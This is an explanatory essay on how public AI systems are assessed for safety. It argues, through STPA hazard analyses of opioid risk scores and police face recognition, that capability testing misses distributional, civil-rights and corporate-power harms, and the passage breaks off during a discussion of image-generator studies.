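# Social-Impact Analysis in the Safety Assessment of Public AI Systems

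## How AI systems are assessed for safety, and which social effects are left out

A public AI system is one that a public body or a company uses on or for members of the public, including people who did not choose to use it. A welfare agency might use a model to score how likely each housing benefit claim is to contain an error, and send the high-scoring claims to an investigator. A police force might use a system that compares a still from a shop's camera with a database of photographs and ranks the possible matches. A company might run a chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms, their landlord or an election. The chatbot's users know they are using it, but benefit claimants may not know that a model scored their claims, and people whose photographs are in the police database may not know that the police searched it.

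A safety assessment is a structured judgement of what harm a public AI system could cause and whether its safeguards are adequate. Assessors may carry one out before the system goes into use, and sometimes while it is in use. The practice comes from engineering, and people working on AI safety have adopted much of its vocabulary but less of its procedure.

### Safety assessment in engineering and in AI

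Engineers who assess an aircraft's safety start from losses, the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as a fatal collision. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard even if they don't collide. One of several methods for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works back from losses to the decisions and missing feedback that could cause them. For each hazard, the engineers set requirements, such as a minimum distance or a second sensor, and collect evidence that the design meets them. In many industries, engineers present this evidence as a safety case, an argument that the safeguards will hold in the conditions the designers expect.

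The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes the usual engineering approach, which considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society accepts in that setting. Risk depends on how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Engineers cannot calculate the tolerable level on their own, and the report treats setting it as a joint task for engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The approach has a strong record. For example, at the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

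In the same set of definitions, though, harm typically means physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A benefits model that wrongly stops a family's payments causes none of these directly, so an assessor who kept to the usual meaning of harm could leave the loss off the list and miss it. The procedure allows a longer list, since a loss is whatever the people with a stake regard as unacceptable.

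For AI models, "safety assessment" usually has the narrower meaning of testing a model's output. In capability tests, developers give the model a fixed set of tasks or prompts and score its output for factual errors, stereotypes, or usable help with something dangerous. In adversarial tests, people or other models try to provoke bad output. Developers may then compare the results with a risk threshold, which is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or a regulator examines the model more closely. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, benchmarks (standard test sets with a score) help identify models that pose systemic risks.

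*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks that the designers specified in advance, and 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose. Most benchmarks therefore leave out severity, one of the two components of risk. They capture the other component, frequency, only roughly, because the share of test prompts that a model fails is not the same as how often it fails in use. The paper combines benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant prompts are in real traffic, and finds that models with similar scores could differ tenfold in the risk they would pose once deployed.

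### What a test of the software leaves open

What happens to a suspect depends on how a police force uses its face-matching software, as well as on the software itself. Suppose two forces use the same software, with the same error rate. One treats the top match as a lead that officers must confirm by other means, and the other treats it as grounds for arrest. The second force will arrest more innocent people. For this reason, the term "sociotechnical system" covers the software together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in practice.

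*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that AI evaluation needs to shift its focus from components to systems, as safety engineering already has. Older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained settings. Assessors worked out how each component could fail and treated the combined findings as an assessment of the whole. This doesn't work where software and people interact with a great deal of freedom, because the interaction can cause harm even when no single component has failed.

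A design-level concern is about choices fixed before anyone uses a sociotechnical system, such as its purpose, data, target measure, threshold, appeal route or supplier contract. In the benefits example, these choices include whether the model looks for overpayments or for people missing out on money they are owed, what score stops a payment, and whether the contract lets the agency inspect the model. Any of them can cause harm even when the model performs exactly as specified. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", is a partial counterpart in engineering. It covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities, or misuse that the designers could have foreseen. It does not cover whether the intended function was a good one.

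Public AI systems repeatedly raise three kinds of design-level concern. Distributional effects are how a system's benefits, errors and burdens are divided among groups of people. Civil-rights impacts are effects on legally protected rights such as equal treatment, due process, privacy and liberty. Corporate power is a company's ability to set the terms on which others build, use, examine or replace a system, even against the interests of the people the system affects.

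### Social impact assessment

Social scientists have worked on problems of this kind for half a century, mostly for dams, roads and pipelines. A social impact assessment is a study of how a planned project will change the lives of the people it affects, compared with life without it. The practice grew out of American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any action that significantly affects "the quality of the human environment", and to use the social sciences in preparing it. The term "social impact assessment" first appeared while the Department of the Interior was preparing its statement for the Trans-Alaska pipeline.

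For two decades, agencies assessed social impacts in their own ways or not at all. The Interorganizational Committee's *Guidelines and Principles For Social Impact Assessment* (1994) was the first systematic, interdisciplinary statement of what such an assessment should contain. The committee, a group of American social scientists, recalled that planners before the 1969 law had looked chiefly at economics, assumed that money could make up for any damage, and worried little about clearing whole neighbourhoods so long as comparable housing existed elsewhere. It defined social impacts broadly, as consequences for the ways in which people "live, work, play, relate to one another" and organise to meet their needs. The forecast impact of a project is the difference between the future with it and the future without it. Nobody can observe either future, so the assessor makes the forecast by studying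 a similar place where a similar project has already gone ahead.

In its guidelines, the Interorganizational Committee also asked assessors to identify who would gain and who would lose, with special attention to groups with little political or economic power, whose losses summary statistics can hide. Assessors were to address the concerns that matter, even if they are hard to measure, and to report problems to the project's planners while the design could still change. The committee's list of variables to study includes "distribution of power and authority". A revised version, *Principles and guidelines for social impact assessment in the USA* (Burdge, Chamley and colleagues, 2003), arranges the guidance under six principles, the first of which is about understanding the local and regional setting.

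A safety assessor examining the benefits model asks what harm it could do and whether the safeguards keep the risk tolerable. A social impact assessor asks how claimants' lives will differ from what they would have been under the agency's old procedure. That comparison can favour the model, because human caseworkers make mistakes too. The social impact assessor also has to say whose lives change. Engineers define risk as a total, so two designs that each wrongly stop 200 payments a year carry the same risk if the payments are of similar importance, even if nearly all the payments stopped by one design belong to claimants who speak little English.

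Social impact assessment has a different weakness. Under the 1969 law, an agency that has properly analysed a harmful effect may go ahead anyway, whereas a safety engineer who finds an intolerable risk is supposed to change the design until the risk comes down. The Interorganizational Committee said that an agency's greatest legal exposure comes from failing to analyse negative impacts, not from causing them.

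### What current assessments cover

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues made the first serious attempt to count how many AI evaluations examine the software itself and how many examine the setting in which it is used. They sorted evaluations into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether users come to believe those statements, which depends on who the users are and how the product presents its output. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on the wider society, such as whether trust in shared sources of information declines. The layers have no fixed order, and their boundaries are gradual.

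The researchers then collected every evaluation they knew of that had been applied to a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) and assigned each to a layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary of the work, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. Coverage was uneven even in areas with many evaluations. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% dealt with associations between occupation and gender and treated gender as binary, while age, religion, disability and class got little or no attention.

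These percentages are three years old and describe the field in the early days of mass-market chatbots. They cover only evaluations that one group of researchers and reviewers knew about, and they ignore size, so a year of fieldwork in a hospital counts the same as an automated test. They also exclude benefit-scoring models and face recognition, which are not generative systems. These limitations are unlikely to explain a ratio of about sixteen to one between the first layer and the third, so the percentages still give a rough picture of where the effort went.

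The division of responsibility for assessment may partly explain why some social effects are left out. Weidinger and Isaac gave the main responsibility for capability tests to the companies that build models, for human interaction to application developers and designated public authorities, and for systemic impact to governments and other outside parties. This division assigns each layer to those best placed to observe it, but the bodies responsible for systemic impact did not build the system and may have little access to it.

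A second project, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), began with workshops involving thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. It defined social impact as the effect of a system on people and society over any length of time, with a focus on impacts that are active, measurable and harmful. This is narrower than the committee's 1994 definition, which includes good effects and does not require impacts to be measurable. Its taxonomy of what to evaluate has two parts.

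The first part covers what an evaluator can examine in a base system, before anyone has decided what to use it for:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance, meaning that the system works less well for some groups
- environmental costs, such as the energy a system uses and the carbon it causes to be emitted
- privacy, including the risk that a model leaks personal data it was trained on
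- financial costs of training and running the system
- data and content moderation labour, meaning the conditions of the people who label data and screen disturbing material

The second part covers effects that appear only among people and in society:

- trustworthiness and autonomy
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority
- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

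Distributional effects appear throughout both parts, but corporate power gets less attention. Solaiman and colleagues mention that high training costs concentrate the market. However, their two subheadings under concentration of authority cover other topics: military and surveillance uses, and the imposition of norms and values. A public body's dependence on its supplier has no heading of its own.

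*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the first large-scale count of how much developers report about the social impacts of their models. The version in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference has the fullest data. The study covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build products on. The researchers collected what developers published at the release of 186 models, including technical reports, model cards (short documents that describe a model and its test results), blog posts and press releases. They added 248 sources published after release, mainly academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of these, developers alone produced 17, and in the remaining 20 a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

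Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of the seven base-system dimensions. A 0 means no evaluation, a 1 means a vague mention such as "we check for this", a 2 means a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, where a benchmark makes little sense, the annotators gave credit for information on hardware and resource use. As a check, a second annotator independently scored a subset of 390 items.

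Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. In a regression that allowed for differences between providers, countries and regions, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 100 times lower for developers' reports, depending on the dimension. This gap is somewhat overstated because Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for work on each dimension. A paper on bias was in the sample because it dealt with bias, whereas a release report got a zero for every dimension it skipped. But 0.77 is too high for reports published at release, which average about 0.56 when calculated from the study's quarterly figures. The higher number apparently includes the fuller reports that developers sometimes publish months later, when many people have already adopted the model.

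Weighting those quarterly figures by the number of releases also gives yearly averages:

| Dimension | 2022 (17 releases) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, first three quarters (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Disparate performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
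| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest, from the best-covered dimension in 2022 to one of the worst. Bias reporting also fell, but it recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter, across 11 releases, so that decline looks less certain. Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual companies from release to release, which suggests that the trends aren't only due to new companies that report nothing and lower the average. Meta reported in some detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

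The researchers also held ten interviews, of 45 to 90 minutes each, with people who develop, evaluate or govern models. One interviewee from a for-profit company called the environment "a touchy subject" on which firms prefer to report nothing. Another admitted to playing down bias in the current political climate, and said evaluations tend to run when they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content was covered comparatively well for similar reasons, since toxic output embarrasses a company and corporate risk managers already watch for it. With only ten interviewees, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts in North America and Europe, the study cannot establish how common these motives are. But the interviews, and the fact that companies used to report emissions and then stopped, make it harder to attribute the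 gaps to technical difficulty alone.

Outside researchers cannot fill some of the gaps in developers' reporting on social impact. Only 15 of 186 developers' release reports (8.06%) contained anything on moderation labour, and outside evaluations of it were almost as scarce. A university researcher can test a model for bias through its public interface, but cannot find out that way how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or what they earned. Energy use and cost are also mostly impossible to determine from outside.

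A high score does not mean that the underlying test was sound, because Reuel and colleagues recorded only whether a report was present and how detailed it was. They also excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because those concern subjects like biosecurity. A low score therefore does not rule out thorough testing for weapons risks.

For public AI systems, the most important choice Reuel and colleagues made was to leave out all five society-level categories, including inequality and concentration of authority. They reasonably argue that these effects depend on where and how someone deploys a model, which the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know. They expect domain-specific rules to cover the evaluation of particular applications. A developer could therefore score 3 on every dimension, and a claimant whose payments had stopped would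 still not learn who chose the threshold, how to appeal, or whether the agency can inspect the model it bought.

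## Social harm as a loss: a hazard analysis worked through

To cover the claimant's stopped payments, an assessment would have to start with that loss and work back to the threshold, the appeal route and the contract. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backward in this way. Engineers use it mainly for aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants, but its definitions don't limit it to physical injury, and since 2022 a few researchers have tried it on social harm. The most detailed attempt concerns a risk score that many American doctors and pharmacists see before they give a patient opioids.

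### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) write that older methods, which analyze components one at a time, assume that components work independently, behave the same in isolation as in the system, and have no feedback loops between them. These assumptions were accurate enough for electromechanical machines but are much less accurate for systems that depend on software.

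One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal whenever the legs unfolded, as such sensors normally do. Nobody had written this into the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A more everyday case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. The device, the cars and the ferries all worked as designed, but the rental cars could not drive off at the other end, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

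Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem: an accident happens when controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part broke. Controls include a pilot's commands and a software interlock, as well as regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture. A medical licensing board is therefore a controller in the same sense as an autopilot. STPA applies the model before an accident happens, and the analyst can put people, rules and software on one diagram.

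### The four steps

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, beginning with losses. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas count damage to reputation and leaks of sensitive information as losses, along with injury and property damage. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are system states that would lead to those losses in the worst outside conditions. A hazard is distinct from its causes. For example, brake failure can cause the hazard "the vehicle is too close to an obstacle." Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not referring to individual components in any of them.

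For the benefits model, one hazard would be "the agency stops payments to a household that is entitled to them". This leads to a loss if, say, the household has no savings. The corresponding safety constraint is that the agency must not stop payments to an entitled household. A second constraint is that if the agency does stop such payments, it must find out and restore them before the rent is due. Both constraints leave open whether the solution is a better model, more caseworkers or something else, because choosing one this early could keep analysts from seeing a better one.

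In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. Control actions point down and feedback points up. A manager sets the score that triggers an investigation, the model ranks claims, investigators stop payments, and appeals carry information back up. If appeals go to a separate office that never tells the manager how many succeed, the diagram has a gap where that feedback should be.

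The third step is to find unsafe control actions by asking how each control action could create a hazard. The hazard might come from withholding the action, taking it at all, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too late or too soon. For example, when an agency decides whether to restore payments, it creates a hazard if it fails to restore them to an entitled household, restores them after the eviction, or restores only part. It also creates one if it pays a household that isn't entitled and later demands the money back.

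In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a sound decision might not take effect. For example, the manager may believe the model is more accurate than it is, or the restored payment may go to a closed bank account. Each scenario suggests further requirements, and anyone can trace a requirement back through the unsafe control action and the hazard to a loss.

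STPA does not estimate how often a hazard will occur. This makes it easier to include social harms for which nobody has data, but the resulting list has no measured order of importance. The quality of the list also depends on who defines the losses. The handbook says that management, government regulations or customers may do so, and a benefit claimant is none of these.

### Which harms the boundary lets in

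Before listing hazards, the analyst has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city, so the hazard is "the plant releases radioactive material", and the wind and the city are part of the worst-case conditions outside the system.

This rule works well for a plant with a fence around it. With a public AI system, the answer depends on whose control the analyst has in mind. A supplier controls the software, a hospital controls how its staff use it, and a state controls whether they have to. The opioid risk score looks like a different hazard from each position:

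| What the boundary encloses | A hazard that can now appear |
|---|---|
| The scoring software | A patient's score does not match the patient's real risk |
| Also doctors and pharmacists | A patient loses treatment after a correct score |
| Also the licensing boards and police who watch doctors | Doctors turn away whole groups of patients to protect themselves |
| Also the state's choice of what the score should predict | The state succeeds on its chosen measure while overdoses rise |

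An analyst who stops at the first row can make no mistakes there and still miss the other three. Losses such as a patient's pain may lie outside the system boundary, but the analyst can set requirements only for controllers inside it.

### Prescription-drug risk scores

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring program, an electronic register of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. In many states, software turns each patient's record into a score for the risk of misuse or overdose. For *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues informally searched state websites and found that 27 of 51 jurisdictions used a machine-learning score as a major part of their program. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use one. Many of these jurisdictions and businesses had the same supplier.

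The researchers had published this case by itself the year before, in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022). The team of five machine-learning researchers, one sociologist and one STPA expert had no access to the scoring system or its data, and worked from operating manuals, pharmacy procedures, state law, training documents and published attempts to rebuild similar models. These sources are enough to draw a control structure, which mostly records who decides what, but not to establish what the software does. Jennifer Oliva's law review article *Dosing Discrimination* lists criminal history, sexual trauma history and distance travelled for treatment among the risk indicators in NarxCare, the most widely used product. The supplier, Appriss, told a reporter for Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) that the scores use only the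 states' own registers and don't include distance. An outside analyst can list "the supplier chose harmful inputs" as a possibility, but can't tell whether it happened.

Starting from an existing taxonomy of harms that algorithms cause, Jatho and colleagues wrote down more than thirty potential losses and then merged them into five:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- disparity of benefit or harm between groups
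- social or economic injury, such as lost work, a damaged reputation or a breach of privacy
- damage to the quality of healthcare, such as a doctor dropping a patient or losing the freedom to use clinical judgement
- coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, when a patient turns to illegal drugs or comes under police scrutiny

Merging the long list of losses into a short one made the analysis manageable but removed some detail. The short list doesn't mention doctors' and pharmacists' licences or the cost of their liability insurance, which are both on the long list. An analyst who reads only the short list could overlook why a careful doctor would refuse a patient in pain.

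The team then identified eleven hazards and marked which of the five losses each could cause. Counting the marks gives this picture:

| Hazard | Kinds of loss it could cause (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Somebody leaks the score | 5 |
| Score too high for the patient | 4 |
| A doctor or pharmacy abandons the patient | 4 |
| Patient doesn't get the most effective treatment | 4 |
| Too many false positives | 4 |
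| Under-prescribing | 3 |
| Patient gives up on the medical system | 3 |
| Score too low for the patient | 2 |
| Over-prescribing | 2 |
| Too many false negatives | 2 |
| Problematic or biased data | 2 |

A score that is too high can lead to twice as many kinds of loss as one that is too low, but the table leaves out how severe or frequent those losses are, and one wrongly low score can end in a death. Some entries also break the handbook's rules, such as biased data and false positives, which are causes of hazards. Listing causes with hazards is risky because a supplier could clean its data, tick off that entry, and leave patients just as likely to lose their doctor.

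Jatho and colleagues drew seven main control loops and analysed the two they thought had the most impact. In the patient care loop, the control action is giving the score to a doctor or pharmacist. If the system gives no score, the value defaults to zero, which is hazardous for a patient who is prone to addiction. A score that is too low can lead to over-prescribing. One that is too high can lead to under-prescribing, abandonment and the patient giving up on medicine. (The team had changed the last of the standard questions from "too long or too briefly" to "too much or too little", which suits a number better.)

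The team also marked providing a score at all as hazardous, because even an accurate score can lead a doctor to abandon a patient. Accuracy tests could not have revealed this hazard. They marked timing as not applicable, which is harder to accept. If a score still contains an error weeks after the patient reported it, any correction will come too late.

In the second loop, the developers are the controllers, and their control actions are five early decisions: defining the problem, choosing what the model optimises, selecting data, selecting features and normalising the data. The analysis identified 13 unsafe control actions across the two loops.

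### One chain, from a high score to a requirement

Wired's article describes a patient whose case fits the analysis closely. In July 2020 a 32-year-old woman in Michigan, whom the magazine calls Kathryn, was in hospital receiving intravenous opioids for severe pain from endometriosis. On the fourth day a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, and mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist stopped treating her, citing a NarxCare report.

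Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation in her two sick dogs. Their vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, and prescriptions for animals go under the owner's name. Her records apparently resembled those of someone collecting drugs from many doctors. Appriss says that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. Kathryn also had her own prescription for a benzodiazepine, which is a known risk in combination with opioids, so the dogs' prescriptions may not account for her whole score.

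Working back from the loss, the chain looks like this:

1. **Loss:** a patient has untreated pain and no doctor.
2. **Hazard:** doctors abandon a patient who needs treatment.
3. **Unsafe control action:** the system gives the doctor a score that is too high for this patient.
4. **Loss scenario:** the software counts drugs prescribed for animals. The doctor, who could lose a licence for prescribing to the wrong person, acts on the number without asking about it. The patient first hears of the score when treatment stops, and has no clear way to correct it.
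5. **Requirements:** a score must reflect only drugs prescribed for that patient. A doctor must not end treatment because of a score without going through the underlying prescriptions with the patient. If a patient loses treatment over a wrong score, the state must learn of it and correct the record within a set number of days.

More accurate software would meet only the first of these requirements. Hospitals and licensing boards are responsible for the second, and the state that runs the register is responsible for the third. Jatho and colleagues do not write requirements themselves. They treat their list of unsafe control actions as a ready-made source from which developers can write them.

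The researchers' tables contain every link in the chain except the dogs' prescriptions. To find that link, someone on the team would have had to know how registers file veterinary prescriptions. The researchers acknowledge the general problem in a footnote, saying that an STPA is limited by the team's expertise much more than a conventional safety analysis is.

### The goal and the target measure

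States adopted the scores to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses. According to Jatho and colleagues, the scores are instead built to minimise drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. This target rests on the assumption that less diversion saves lives. The team argues that it could instead lead to more deaths. Doctors know that others look at the scores of all their patients, so they have a reason to refuse high-scoring patients, and some of those patients will buy more dangerous drugs on the street.

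The claim about the target is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. The state manuals the team read describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", and Appriss sells one of its numbers as an Overdose Risk Score. The product may therefore have several targets, or a target closer to the stated goal than the paper suggests.

To support its argument about deaths, the paper cites national statistics showing that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted monitoring programs, while the overdose death rate rose. These trends don't show that the score caused any deaths. Wired reports that opioid prescribing fell by 60% between 2011 and 2020 and that the overdose death rate at least doubled, but illegally made fentanyl spread over the same years. Cuts in prescribing may have pushed some people towards fentanyl, but a national trend can't show how many, or separate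 the score's effect from that of the laws, the police and the doctors' own caution.

Better evidence partly contradicts this. Kilby's (2016) doctoral thesis, *The economics of pain management*, used differences in when states introduced monitoring laws to estimate the laws' effects. The resulting restrictions on prescribing reduced opioid overdose deaths by about 12%, but they also increased pain among hospital patients, days of missed work among injured and disabled workers, and medical spending. Kilby put the costs at roughly $12.1 billion a year and the value of the lives saved at $7.3 billion. Heroin use also rose in the short run when the supply of prescription opioids shrank, which gives some support to the feared mechanism. These results concern monitoring laws in general, not the machine-learning scores, so they don't settle the matter. Jatho and colleagues cite the thesis but don't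 mention the 12% reduction in deaths.

The hazard can still stay on the list. STPA requires only that a system state could lead to a loss in bad conditions, and there is individual-level evidence that this one could. Wired cites research on long-term opioid patients in which stopping the prescription without effective alternative care was associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death. It would be reasonable to require any state that uses the score to track overdoses and untreated pain alongside diversion.

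The paper also says that STPA revealed the mismatch immediately, whereas earlier researchers needed substantial effort to find it. But the team had read the earlier research, which would have made the mismatch much easier to find.

### How often the score is wrong

Jatho and colleagues take two error figures from Kilby's later work on models built from the same kinds of data and features as the commercial scores. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true cases, meaning they needed the intervention the score is supposed to target. This group contained 37% of all true cases.

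Out of 100,000 patients, 1,000 have scores in the top 1%. Of these, 110 are true cases and 890 are not. If 110 is 37% of all true cases, there are about 297 in total, and about 187 of them are outside the top 1%. So a doctor who refused opioids to everyone in the top 1% would be wrong about eight in nine of those patients and would still miss most of the true cases.

An independent test of a similar product gives worse results. Epic, a company that sells health record software, introduced an Opioid Risk Score in 2019. Hooker and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, compared the score with what happened to 704,764 primary care patients over the following year. The raw counts appear in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*. The score put 2,665 patients at high risk, and 185 of them went on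 to have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. So did 2,177 of the 702,099 patients it put at low risk. Here are both sets of figures per 100,000 patients:

| | Models like the state scores (top 1% flagged) | Epic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, true case | 110 | 26 |
| Flagged, not a case | 890 | 352 |
| Not flagged, true case | 187 | 309 |
| All true cases | 297 | 335 |

The products flag different shares of patients and don't predict exactly the same outcome, so the columns don't show which product is better. In both columns, about three patients in a thousand are true cases, which makes the figures in the first column more believable.

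Epic's score had a c-statistic, a common measure of model quality, of 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent. Given a random patient who had the outcome and a random patient who didn't, the model gives the first a higher score about 82% of the time. Yet 93% of the patients it flagged did not have the outcome, and it missed 92% of the patients who did. When an outcome is this rare, a model can be good at ranking people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. A developer who reported only the c-statistic would be describing one component of the system and leaving out these errors.

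The figures also show that the scores can be useful. If 37% of true cases are in the top 1%, a patient in that group is 37 times as likely as the average patient to be a true case. This can help a clinic decide whom to talk to about overdose, because a conversation does very little harm to the other 890 patients. Withholding pain relief on the same basis does a great deal of harm. Epic's score is meant to help clinics choose whom to talk to. According to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, the score's design tolerates nine false alarms for every true one, and whether that is safe depends on what a clinic does after the alarm.

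Some doctors value the scores. Vivek Parwani, who directed an emergency department at Yale New Haven Hospital, said that NarxCare helped staff detect abuse earlier and intervene. UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* quotes him from a case study sponsored by Appriss. STPA accounts for this kind of benefit only indirectly, through the hazard of a missing score. It does not compare patients' treatment with what doctors would have done without the software, which is the task of a social impact assessment. Before any software scored patients, doctors were already refusing them pain medication on weak grounds, and more often if they were Black.

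### Police face recognition

The second case in the 2023 paper is a system that police use to search for a suspect's face in a database of photographs. Again, the researchers had no access to the police version or its data. They had limited access to the system for evaluation, and also worked from patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, testimony to Congress and technical documentation.

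The hazard analysis separated losses to individuals from losses that only make sense for a society. The five individual losses are physical harm or harassment, missed opportunities such as a job lost after a wrongful arrest, wasted time and money, lost confidence in the justice system, and lost privacy. The four societal losses are injustice, wasted public resources, lost opportunity for a whole population or demographic group, and a surveillance state or the perception of one. This improves on the first case, where every social harm had to fit under headings that mostly describe harm to one patient. If officers repeatedly arrest the wrong people in one neighbourhood, residents may stop reporting crimes, and adding up the harm to each person arrested would not capture that.

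The team identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. Their control structure covered both police operations and software development, but they analysed only development, in three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, modelling, and deployment with later monitoring. One of the developers' control actions is to define good performance in both social and technical terms. If they leave out the social part, they may deliver software with a high accuracy figure and no warning about look-alikes. An investigator then trusts the top match too much, a witness who sees the photograph agrees, and a judge issues a warrant for the wrong person.

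The team analysed only the development side, which limited what they could recommend. Several of their hazards concern the police, including poor training and investigators who trust the software too readily. But since all 32 unsafe control actions belong to developers, the analysis yields no requirements for police forces, such as a rule that officers must confirm a match by other means before an arrest. The requirements would be the same however a force used the software.

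Lack of access also leaves some entries ambiguous. Jatho and colleagues write that a match threshold set too low will produce missed matches and one set too high will produce false matches. This is correct for software that measures the distance between two faces, but the effects are reversed for software that measures similarity. A developer using similarity software who lowered the threshold to reduce false matches would make them more common.

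The paper's best-known kind of arithmetic illustrates a real risk of mass scanning but is little help in estimating how often a single search goes wrong. If police ran a system with 99.9% accuracy on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. An ordinary investigation instead compares one photograph with a whole database, and the number of wrong candidates depends on the size of the database, the match threshold and how many matches the software returns.

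### The sociologist and the missing comparison

Jatho and colleagues write that involving a sociologist "paid dividends in both" analyses. This is a remark rather than a finding, and they don't say which losses or hazards the sociologist contributed. The second team, as listed, had four machine-learning researchers, one STPA expert and no sociologist. Four people worked on both cases and may have applied what they learned from the sociologist to the second, but the paper doesn't describe how.

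No second team analysed either system, and nobody tried another method on the same material, so there is no way to tell how many of the hazards came from STPA, how many from the taxonomy of harms, and how many from the team's reading. A direct test would give the same documents to several teams that differ only in whether they include a sociologist, and have outsiders judge the lists without knowing who wrote them.

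Leveson and Thomas cite comparisons with older methods and write that, in all of them, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, they are promoting their own method, and the comparisons concern engineered systems. The claim about cost is also open to dispute, since *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes using language models to help with STPA, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. The 30 practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) gave reactions to the idea of using STPA, but the interviews did not test its results.

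### Image generators and later guidelines

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from a different group, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), who studied professional artists' use of text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who build or evaluate such models. The lead author then applied both STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, to three parts of the process: preparing training data, combining the model with its filters in a product, and using the product. In the older method, the analyst goes through a process step by step, asks how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Analyzing one part with one method took 10 to 12 hours.

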